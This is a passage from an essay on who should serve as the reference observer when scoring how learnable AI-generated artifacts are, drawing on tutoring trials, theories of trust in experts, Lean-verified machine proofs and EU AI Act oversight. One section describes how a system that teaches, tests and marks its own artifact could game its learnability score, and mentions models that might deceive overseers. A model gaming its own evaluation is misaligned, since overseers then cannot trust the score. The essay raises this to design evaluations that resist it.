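To test a judge as a proxy for a population, an evaluator would have to check whether it reproduces the differences between people. Two artifacts may each be learnable for half of the population, but with one, half of every group succeeds, and with the other, all the graduates succeed and nobody else does. A judge that predicts 50% for both gets the average right but misses this difference. The evaluator could ask the judge to predict the share of each group that will pass an unaided transfer test, and compare the predictions with a panel's results. In Cui and colleagues'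 experiment, o3 and the students gained from different plans, which is a reason to run such a test before relying on any judge.

### Panels, boundaries and unsettled choices

Representative panels take a lot of labor, especially for group profiles. When about half of a group can learn an artifact, an evaluator needs roughly 385 people to estimate that share to within five percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level. Eight groups would require about 3,100 people. If each person studied for 20 hours, testing one artifact would take more than 60,000 hours, or around 30 years of full-time work. By comparison, ARC Prize's testers spent at most half an hour on each game.

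Evaluators can avoid most of that cost if success depends mainly on prior knowledge. A short survey can establish how many people in the population are novices, intermediates and experts, and a small panel from each level can then study the artifact. The invented population is 70% novices, 25% intermediates and 5% experts. If 10% of novices, 90% of intermediates and all the experts pass, the share of the population that would pass is 0.7 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% + 0.05 × 100% = 34.5%. Forty people at each level would give a rough estimate, which would probably be too high because people who volunteer for 20 hours of study tend to be more motivated than those who don't.

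Critics can also object that someone has to decide whether the population includes children, people in other countries, or people who don't speak the language of the explanation, and that this is a political choice. The choice can determine the result. A developer who defined the audience as people with some training in mathematics would report that 100% can learn method B, instead of 30%. The Working Party's "intended audience" has the same weakness whenever a company chooses that audience itself.

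Defining a novice and an expert also involves choices, though they are easier to overlook. The people the artifact affects are a sensible starting point, as in CK's case, and someone other than the developer should draw the boundary. An evaluator can also publish the score for two or three plausible populations. If the verdict is the same for all of them, the evaluator doesn't need to settle the political argument first.

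A group profile has a different problem, because it can show differences between groups without settling which explanation is best. In the table of explanations, the course reaches the most people in both language groups, so it ranks above the other two. But if another explanation reached all three second-language readers and only five of the seven first-language readers, the figures alone wouldn't determine which was better.

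Evaluators can decide how to handle such cases before they see any results, for example by requiring at least half of every group to succeed. Under that rule, only the course in the table passes. With many groups, the rule will also produce false alarms. If each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of falling below the limit by bad luck, at least one will do so about 64% of the time. It is therefore better to name a few groups in advance and to retest a failing group before rejecting the artifact.

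## The case for the AI-assisted human

People who favour the AI-assisted human as reference observer argue that a person studying alone no longer represents anyone's real situation, because anyone who can't follow a machine-written proof can now paste it into a chatbot and ask what the third line means. In their view, testing an artifact on someone without that help would be like judging a textbook by readers who aren't allowed to use pen and paper.

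An unaided observer can also reject good artifacts. In the worked example, the novice exceeded the limit for method B by three hours, but would have met it with a tutor who made study 15% faster. If the score guides a system's search, the system will stop producing methods like B, even though nearly anyone with a mediocre tutor could learn them.

Go also supports this view. The professionals who improved after 2017 could study with superhuman programs but played their tournament games without them. The best evidence that experts learn from machines therefore comes from people who had a machine's help in their studies.

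Novices also use AI for unfamiliar work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use involved tasks outside the person's own occupation.

### A tutor that keeps track of its pupil

*Agentic interpretability*, Kim and colleagues' proposal for AI systems that teach their users, is the most ambitious form of this idea. Researchers usually try to understand a model by inspecting its internal activity, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Kim and colleagues want the model to help, through a long conversation in which it offers explanations that the person didn't think to ask for. The model gradually infers what the person knows and has misunderstood, while the person comes to understand the model.

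The model's information about the person may be as simple as a note that they have never studied string theory, or as detailed as an explicit map of what they understand. Without any such information, the model can't fit its explanation to what the person lacks, so it succeeds only by luck or by explaining far too much.

AI tutoring could solve two problems from earlier sections. An explanation written for beginners can slow experts down, but a tutor can adapt its explanations to what each pupil already knows. Private lessons can also be far shorter than shared ones, as in Zhu and colleagues' example, and AI tutoring might make them affordable.

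The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study saw AlphaZero's moves without a verbal explanation. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero with a language model that could talk to the player. It might detect that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and choose a new concept within the player's zone of proximal development. It would then set puzzles, answer questions and explain the concept gradually. If no human word fits the concept, the model and the player could agree on a new one.

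Kim and colleagues would test the result by prediction, much as Hughes and colleagues define learnability. They treat a concept as a function $f$ that gives a value $c = f(x, y)$ for an input $x$ and an output $y$. In chess, $c$ might record whether a position shows "superhuman chess concept 23". After the lessons, the person judges new positions, and the score is how often their verdict $\hat c$ matches $c$. Where nobody can look up the true value of $f$, they would use practical results, such as whether the player's chess rating rises.

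These examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments. One difficulty Kim and colleagues describe is that the person's replies affect what the model says next, so no two people get the same lesson. This makes a result hard to reproduce or to trace to a particular feature of the lesson. They expect differences even among experts who went to the same school and work on the same project. They suggest using language models as stand-in pupils during development, but the goal is still to teach real people.

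If the reference observer for a learnability score is "a novice with an AI tutor", the specification therefore also has to include which model the novice uses, what instructions the model has and how long they may talk. Several people should study each artifact, because one good conversation may be luck. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end of the conversation, which other people could check.

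Kim and colleagues' other main caveat is that the method needs a cooperative model. They think inspecting a model's internals may be safer when the stakes are high and the model might deceive people. Even an honest model may explain itself badly, because models are poor at identifying why they succeed or fail. The paper compares them to native speakers who can't state the rules of their grammar.

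### Three kinds of help

An "AI-assisted observer" can have AI help only during study, during the test as well, or from the same system that made the artifact. Scores from these arrangements measure different things.

A person who has help only during study works through the artifact with a tutor and then takes a transfer test unaided. The score measures what the person has learned, and the tutor plays the same role as a good teacher. The tutored novice in the worked example had this kind of help.

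If help continues during the test, the score measures what the person and the tool can do together. This is sensible for people who will always have the tool, but the score depends heavily on how good the tool is alone. Suppose an AI system answers 90% of a test correctly by itself. A person could then score 90% by copying its answers.

| | Before study | After study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
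| Person with the tool | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

The score was almost as high before anyone had studied the artifact, so the 92% alone doesn't show that people understand it very well. Learnability concerns the gain from study, and the tool hides nearly all of the person's gain. If the tool answered everything correctly, no artifact could produce any gain. The person and the tool would then resemble Hughes and colleagues' alien, who already knows too much to find anything new.

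An evaluator who allows help during the test should therefore also report the tool's score alone and the pair's score before study. The person may not add anything. Li and Zheng (*Generativism*, 2026) cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

Help from the system that made the artifact creates a different problem, because that system can influence its own score. It might teach a simpler idea that happens to give the right answer to most test questions. If it also writes the test, it can ask about the parts it taught well. If it marks the answers, a person may pass by agreeing with it. A system trained to get high learnability scores could drift towards any of these behaviors without intending to deceive.

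Kim and colleagues' prediction test has a mild form of this problem, since it scores people against the model's own concept. That suits their purpose of finding out whether people understand the model, but a person could get a perfect score by learning the model's mistakes. A pupil who learned to predict KataGo's judgement perfectly would lose to the same ring attack.

The maker should be allowed to teach, because at first there may be no other teacher for an idea found only in AlphaZero, but someone else must write and mark the test. The test should use an outside standard where one exists, such as results against a strong opponent. Evaluators could also give a second group an independent tutor and, if the two groups' results differed greatly, look closely at what the maker had taught.

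### What the trials found, with the tool and without it

Several trials have tested whether AI help during study raises unaided scores. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes one of the best known, which involved nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the students came from about fifty classes in one large school. The trial's four 90-minute sessions, held in autumn 2023, covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

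The control group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, a similar program with safeguards. GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, a Knowledge at Wharton article from the researchers' university. All the students then took an exam without AI.

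| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | baseline | baseline |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

The 127% figure is from The Machine Herald (2026), a news site with articles written by a language model.

An evaluator who tested students while they could use the tool would have ranked both programs far above the textbook. On the unaided exam, students who had practiced with GPT Base did worse than those who had used a textbook. Bastani and colleagues explain that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook, so its tutoring multiplier, as defined in the worked example, was about 1.

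The programs date from 2023, and language models have improved a lot since then. But a better model also gives better answers to students who only want to copy them, so the safeguards may matter more than the model.

A Harvard trial had a more encouraging result. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues compared a custom AI tutor with classes taught by experienced instructors. The 194 physics undergraduates studied surface tension and fluid flow in consecutive weeks, and the groups swapped methods after the first. The trial compared what students had learned from the lessons, not how well they worked while the tutor was helping.

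The comparison was demanding because Kestin's students do more than listen to lectures. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, they first work on problems with their classmates, then get feedback and short explanations. The students who used the tutor learned more in less time. In the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (2024), Kestin and colleagues wrote that students learned "more than twice as much", but in the published abstract they wrote "significantly more". The trial lasted two weeks, so it can't show how much students remember months later.

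Kestin's tutor involved a good deal of human preparation. According to KQED, he gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class and instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. GPT Tutor also had input from teachers.

Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial of LearnLM, a tutoring system from Google, in which human tutors played an even larger part. In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 received mathematics tutoring by text chat. The system drafted replies, and a human tutor approved or edited each one before the student saw it. Stanford SCALE counts this as one of two randomised trials in which AI within live tutoring improved students' results. The improvement came from the AI and the human tutor together.

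So each of these tutors relied on someone who already understood the subject. Such a person is easy to find for school mathematics or fluid flow, but may not exist for a new machine strategy or proof. The trials support the assumption that tutors can help with prerequisites, but they are much weaker evidence that a tutor can explain an artifact nobody yet understands.

Results for people who use AI without such preparation are mixed. Li and Zheng describe seven experiments by Melumad and Yun, in which 10,462 people learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary Google results. Those who read the summaries reported shallower knowledge and later wrote sparser, less original advice, which other people were less likely to adopt. Melumad and Yun think this happened because the summaries left readers less to find, compare and combine for themselves.

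How people use the tool also seems to matter. Li and Zheng also cite a study by Ding and colleagues of university students who used ChatGPT to go over exam questions they had got wrong. Students who asked more active and constructive questions improved more on later exams. This doesn't prove that the questions caused the improvement, because more motivated students may have asked better ones.

*AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 68 experiments in which generative AI had a moderate positive effect on learning, but results varied widely between settings. That variation makes it hard to define a standard tutored observer. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, comparable groups of students practised the same mathematics with GPT Base or GPT Tutor, and the results differed between the two tools.

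### Finished work that people can't defend

Ma and colleagues' study shows what a test with AI help can miss. They had 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while doing a hiring exercise for data scientists. The participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent that could write and run code. Ma and colleagues rated eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on self-reported data-science experience.

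The exercise was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions said that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a stand-in. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent just the instructions, it built the stand-in from the same variables it used for prediction. The resulting model was over 90% accurate, but this meant nothing because the reasoning was circular.

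Novices' work was on average 14.6% more complete than experts' work, but slightly less valid, at 50% against 59%. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22% when Ma and colleagues asked them about what they had built, including which data the model used and whether it had this flaw. Two designers handed in complete work but scored zero on these questions.

But expertise didn't guarantee understanding, since three of the eight experts also scored zero. One of the three had given the whole job to several agents and run out of time before checking the result.

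People who understood their work had usually finished less of it. The seven who understood most had completed 30% of the exercise on average, and the other eleven had completed 76%. The time limit probably explains part of this trade-off, since the original exercise allowed several days.

The study also illustrates why a system shouldn't examine itself. Two participants used the agent to check its own work. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked whether the result met all the requirements. Both handed in complete work, but neither discovered that their model was circular. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 trained a circular one, and none of them noticed.

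Participants who trusted AI more at the start felt more confident in their results, but their work was no more complete or valid. An evaluator therefore can't replace the test by asking people whether they understood.

This was a small study of one exercise at one company, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. They did not measure what participants knew beforehand, so the study can't show how much anyone learned. It does show that a team's finished work can be a poor measure of what its human member understands.

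Tao An (2025), in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier*, suggests that AI assistance helps novices most on routine tasks, where the AI supplies a competent standard solution, and experts most on complex tasks, where someone has to ask the right question and recognise a bad answer. An bases this partly on informal observation of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, and calls it a source of hypotheses. If this explanation is right, an assisted novice would be a good substitute for an expert on familiar material but a poor one on the newest machine artifacts.

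### Who gains when an expert checks the material

The effort of checking AI output may also explain which learners gain. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call this effort the *judgement burden*. They cite a study of Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI business mentor, in which stronger performers did better and weaker ones did worse, with no change on average. Both groups received similar advice but chose to act on different parts of it.

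Dang and Nguyen studied a first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25, students received AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides in the second half of the course. A teaching assistant the students knew checked everything against the course materials before release, and the label named her as the checker. The first half had no AI-generated materials, and neither half had any the year before. Each year had 85 students, and each half of the course was worth 50 marks in a final exam.

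| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half (no AI materials in either year) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Second half (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

The estimated effect of the materials is 2.34 marks, the difference between the two changes. More than two thirds of it comes from the fall in the first half, so Dang and Nguyen describe the result as protection from a decline. Students may also have moved revision time to the half with the new materials, although marks in the two halves didn't show the pattern that would suggest this.

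Weaker students gained most, with about three quarters of the average effect coming from the bottom fifth of marks. The number of students below 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second-class result, rose from 6 to 16 in the first half and fell from 20 to 9 in the second. When Dang and Nguyen removed the five students with the lowest second-half marks from the earlier year, the average effect fell to 1.56 marks and was no longer statistically significant, but the effect at the 30-mark boundary remained.

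The study can't separate the effect of the checking from the effect of the materials because Dang and Nguyen did not test unchecked materials. Extra podcasts and quizzes might have helped weaker students even without a named checker.

Still, the study is a good reason to state who has checked a tutor's explanations. A novice with an unchecked chatbot is a different observer from a novice with checked materials, who depends on an expert. In the study, checking took only about 2.5 hours over five weeks by one tutor's estimate, because she could compare everything with the lecture slides and readings. A new machine proof has no such reference, so someone would have to understand the proof before checking explanations of it.

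### Is joint work a form of learning?

Shintani's view of what counts as learning when a person works with AI differs from Li and Zheng's. Shintani wants evidence from the learner alone. Polished work used to be a reasonable sign that its author understood the subject, but AI can now produce it for people who don't. Shintani accepts AI use while someone explores, drafts or codes, but afterwards the person must be able to explain the main claims, justify important decisions or apply the reasoning to a similar problem without the AI.

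Shintani ranks the evidence for this in four levels:

- Level 0 is the finished work and nothing else.
- Level 1 is a general reflection or a declaration of honesty.
- Level 2 is a structured explanation, such as an account of which AI suggestions the person accepted or rejected.
- Level 3 is an oral defence, a short test without AI or a transfer task.

Level 2 may be enough for low-stakes practice, but grades and qualifications require level 3. Shintani also proposes a measure of the gap between work and understanding,

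$$\text{gap} = Q_{\text{work}} - Q_{\text{transfer}},$$

where $Q_{\text{work}}$ is the quality of the submitted work and $Q_{\text{transfer}}$ is the person's result on a test with little or no AI help. A large positive gap suggests that the work overstates what the person can do. The two designers in Ma and colleagues' study would have a gap of 100 points if we took completeness as the quality of their work and their answers as the transfer score. One expert completed 12.5% of the exercise but answered every question correctly, which would give a gap of −87.5.

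Shintani also requires that people can use, check and justify the finished product without the AI system that helped to make it. This standard is useful for machine artifacts because it rules out explanations that exist only in conversation with the maker. Another of Shintani's examples is a readable equation that fits the data but has no statement of where it stops applying. A good transfer test should therefore include cases where the rule does not hold.

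Li and Zheng define learning as "the deliberate co-construction of knowledge through iterative human-AI interaction". They argue that people show learning when they question the AI's output, decide sensibly which work to hand over, improve their prompts and notice when they have stopped understanding. On this view, expertise includes working well with AI as well as knowing a subject.

Part of Li and Zheng's account fits machine artifacts well. Traditionally, people have to understand a subject before they can produce sophisticated work in it. Li and Zheng point out that learners now often start with a finished AI product and come to understand it by questioning it. Go players learned from move 37 in the same order, seeing the move before they understood it.

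Li and Zheng's philosophical argument is less convincing. They draw on the *extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers's idea that an outside resource can be part of a person's thinking if it is reliably available and easy to reach, and if the person automatically accepts what it provides. But Li and Zheng want learners to keep checking AI output even when it sounds right, and the more carefully learners do this, the less the AI meets the last condition.

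In practice, the two sides disagree less than their definitions suggest. Li and Zheng also recommend short oral explanations or transfer tasks without AI, and they would restrict AI where independent ability is the goal. Shintani does not object to skilled work with AI, but does not accept the result as proof of understanding. Neither framework has been properly tested. Shintani assigned all the scores in the worked cases, and Li and Zheng say that nobody has tested their theory.

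The main problem with using joint performance to score learnability is that people can get better at using the tool without learning anything about the artifact. Their joint scores would then rise whichever artifact they had studied. An evaluator could check for this by giving a second group the same amount of practice with the tool on unrelated artifacts. Only the first group's gain beyond the second group's would count as learning from the artifact being scored.

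The score's purpose should decide whether joint performance matters. An engineer who will always have design software can reasonably report what they achieve with it. But people who oversee an AI system may be relying on the same system they are supposed to check. If they passed a test only with that system's help, nobody would know whether they could catch its mistakes.

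## Is it enough that a few people understand?

If an artifact scores well with experts and badly with everyone else, only a few people understand it. Those who favor an expert as the reference observer think this can be enough, because everybody already relies on specialists for most of what they believe. Those who favor a novice or the whole population reply that people need some way to tell which specialists to trust, and that the people who best understand a machine's output may work for the company that built it.

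### Why relying on experts can be rational

The philosopher John Hardwig defended reliance on experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose a patient believes that a drug is safe because she has good reason to think her doctor has good evidence for it. Hardwig argues that this is a good reason for her belief, even though she doesn't have the evidence herself and might not understand it if she did. If she insisted on working everything out alone, she would have fewer and worse-founded beliefs, so deferring is sometimes more rational.

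Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper whose 99 authors measured the lifetime of a kind of subatomic particle. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, so each relied on the others. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it rather than any one member.

This is a strong argument against requiring everyone to understand everything, but a weaker one for scoring artifacts with experts alone, because it assumes that the patient has a good reason to trust her doctor and leaves out where she got it. In the physics example, somebody understood each part of the evidence, which isn't true of every machine proof.

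### How a novice can choose between experts

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, asked where such a reason could come from in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two experts disagree, and a novice who can't judge the subject has to decide which of them to believe. Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence:

- How the experts argue. A novice may not follow the arguments but may notice that one expert answers objections and the other avoids them.
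- How many other experts agree with each side.
- What people who can judge expertise think of the two, including their qualifications.
- Each expert's interests and biases.
- Their track records. A novice can't check most expert claims, but some become easy to check later. Anyone can look up on the right day to see whether a predicted eclipse happens.

Goldman warned that counting experts can mislead, because disciples who believe whatever their guru believes add no evidence. If expert X already accepts a claim H, the agreement of expert Y supports H further only if

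$$P(Y \text{ accepts } H \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ accepts } H \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ false}).$$

Suppose a proof is as likely to be right as wrong, and each referee approves 90% of right proofs and 30% of wrong ones. One approval raises the chance that the proof is right to 75%. A second approval raises it to 90% if the second referee works independently, but leaves it at 75% if that referee always repeats the first one's verdict. If the second referee copies half of the time and otherwise works independently, the second approval raises it to about 81%.

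### What a Lean check guarantees

Machine mathematics is a good test of both arguments. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They cover 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

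*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

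A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of a proof against basic logical axioms. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share a bug. If the kernel accepts a proof with no missing steps or added axioms, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof or the company that owns it.

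Lean checks only the Lean code, and the accompanying paper may contain a different argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example using the theorem that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ whenever $x \ge -1$. The theorem is true, but they wrote a wrong proof of it, which factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x = 0$ that gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument in Lean. It produced a proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted it. A reader who took the check as approval of the written proof would have accepted a false argument.

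Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. To bound a certain number of derivatives of one function, an estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of another. The matching Lean theorem needs five more, so its result is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but checking the code doesn't check the paper's proof.

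The formal statement of a theorem can also be wrong. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorem statements into Lean by hand and reviewed them. Audits by AI models then found mistakes in 11. FormalConjectures, a larger collection, held 3,604 statements by October 2026, and its contributors had made 511 corrections of this kind of mistake. People therefore still have to read the formal statement, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so software can't take over this job completely.

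### What mathematicians want from a proof

For people who only want to know whether a theorem is true, a Lean check is nearly enough, provided someone has read the formal statement carefully. On 20 November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof.

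ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the checks that Andrew Sutherland of MIT has documented. An independent rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the proof file exactly, and two separately written checkers accepted the whole proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Alpöge himself admits he doesn't understand all of its arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

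The observer in this view is a proof checker, which isn't an observer in Hughes and colleagues' sense because it doesn't learn from the proofs it checks. A Lean check therefore can't count towards a learnability score, though it can be useful evidence that a theorem is true.

Other mathematicians judge a proof by whether a specialist can read it. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) looked up the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would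 have thrown it in the bin. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his area and thought seven were interesting, one of which had a Lean proof.

These are individual reactions to a very mixed collection, but measurements also suggest that machine proofs are harder to read. Proving a general fact once and reusing it can often shorten a long proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) estimates that AI-written formal proofs achieve 31% of the compression available to them, compared with 73% for proofs in Lean's main library. Excluding proofs that call automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%.

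For a third group, the observer is the whole community of mathematicians. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs are a residue of mathematical work and that its real product is human understanding. Similarly, the advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release describes publication as a first step towards human understanding (Mediafax, *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*). On this view, the work has only begun when one specialist has mastered a proof.

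None of these groups has the novice in mind, and mathematicians have never expected the public to follow their proofs. Hardwig's argument is strongest here, since most people who benefit from a theorem need only to know that it is true. But the Riemann proof doesn't quite fit his account. His 99 physicists collectively understood the evidence, whereas in November 2026 no group of people understood Alpöge's proof. Those who accepted it ultimately relied on software. That is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it left nobody who could explain the proof or use its ideas elsewhere. According to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026), one team has since compressed the proof to some 76,000 lines, which is less than half a percent of its original length but still very long.

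### When the experts share an employer or an AI

Goldman's tests assume that a novice can hear from more than one side. If the only experts work for the developer, there may be no debate to follow. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders had no proof to criticize. The Navier–Stokes dispute was more useful to a novice. Few people can follow the estimates, but anyone can see that the critics named a specific mismatch and that OpenAI's reply did not rule out that they were right.

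A novice learns little from the experts' agreement if they all consult the same AI. Eigner and colleagues point out that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. Even different models may be less independent than they look. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI-generated proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* with human ones. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human proofs in how they cited earlier results, and this held across models.

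Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports an experiment that shows how little repeating the same check can add. A fairly weak model had to find invalid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Sixteen votes by the model caught 38.4% of the invalid solutions. OSVerify, a tool Liu works on that has one AI agent propose errors and another check whether they are real, caught 70.4% with the same model. Copies of one model can therefore catch more errors if they do different jobs, though they may still share blind spots.

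Qualifications help only if somebody independent awards them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI formed the advisory group on mathematics and AI, although the group describes itself as independent and is based at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group has not endorsed the 722 manuscripts, which is useful for a novice to know. Before awarding its million-dollar prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, a slow process but one the developer doesn't control.

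Nearly everyone in these disputes has a stake in them. OpenAI is planning a stock-market launch, and Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before the Riemann announcement. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of using their ideas. OpenAI denies this, and Alpöge works for its rival. A novice who ignored everyone with a stake would have few experts left. Lean helps most here, because its result doesn't depend on who runs it.

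Track records also remain useful. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In February 2026, OpenAI tried First Proof, a set of ten research problems. It thought at least six of its answers were probably right, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI lowered this to five after experts found one was wrong.

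OpenAI says how many problems its model attempted for the October release, but Sutherland wants it to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model fails more often in some fields. A Lean proof resembles Goldman's eclipse because anyone with a powerful enough computer can check it, but more than half of the main results had no Lean proof.

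When all the experts are insiders, track records and Lean checks are the only evidence on Goldman's list that still helps a novice much. Neither can establish that anyone understands the result, so the case for relying on a few people depends on having some who don't work for the developer, can see the whole artifact and don't all check it with the same AI.

### The trained overseer in EU law

The EU's AI Act also relies on a few trained people. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions covering each system's accuracy and limitations.

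Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and can't do, notice problems, avoid relying on them too much, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have confirmed it separately, which is a legal form of Goldman's independent agreement.

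These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people affected by certain decisions only to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Under the Act, trained overseers should understand the system, while everyone else need only understand the decision. However, the Act sets no test of the overseers' understanding, and much of what they know comes from the developer's own instructions. EU privacy law instead uses the standard of what an average reader would understand.

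Hughes and colleagues' view that overseers need at least partial understanding is a reason to ask for more than a few people understanding. In October 2026, OpenAI published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain type of problem. A Lean check could establish that the disproof is valid, but it wouldn't show an overseer whether anyone could use it to build a dangerously fast algorithm. Someone would have to understand at least the main idea to judge that.

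### Whom each observer protects

The table separates experts who work for the developer from those who don't, because the two groups offer other people very different protection. The AI-assisted observer studies with a tutor and takes the test without help.

| Reference observer | Whose understanding it protects | Whom it leaves out | Use it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | People with no training | People who could learn harder artifacts | Public benefit |
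| Expert who works for the developer | The developer's staff | Everyone who must take their word | Steering search |
| Outside expert | The field, and people who rely on it | People without training | Oversight |
| Whole population, by share who pass | Most people | Small groups, including specialists | Public benefit |
| AI-assisted person | People with a good tutor | People who study alone | Steering search |

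If the goal is public benefit, a novice is a suitable observer, because if a novice can learn an artifact, nearly anyone can learn it without an intermediary. But better-prepared people may be able to learn an artifact that a novice can't.

A score based on the developer's own experts ensures that somebody close to the system understands what it makes. Outsiders have only these experts' word to go on, and most of Goldman's tests fail in that situation. The score still works for guiding a search, because staff can react to new artifacts every day and correct a bad choice before release.

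Outside experts keep the knowledge in the field, where others can learn and criticise it. People without training must still rely on them, though they can compare one expert with another. Outside experts are therefore the best choice for oversight, as long as they have the access and skill to find what insiders miss.

The share of the population that can learn an artifact mostly reflects the understanding of the majority, because it rises only when more people can learn the artifact. Proof C from the worked example would score only 5%. This score suits questions of public benefit because it counts how many people could gain.

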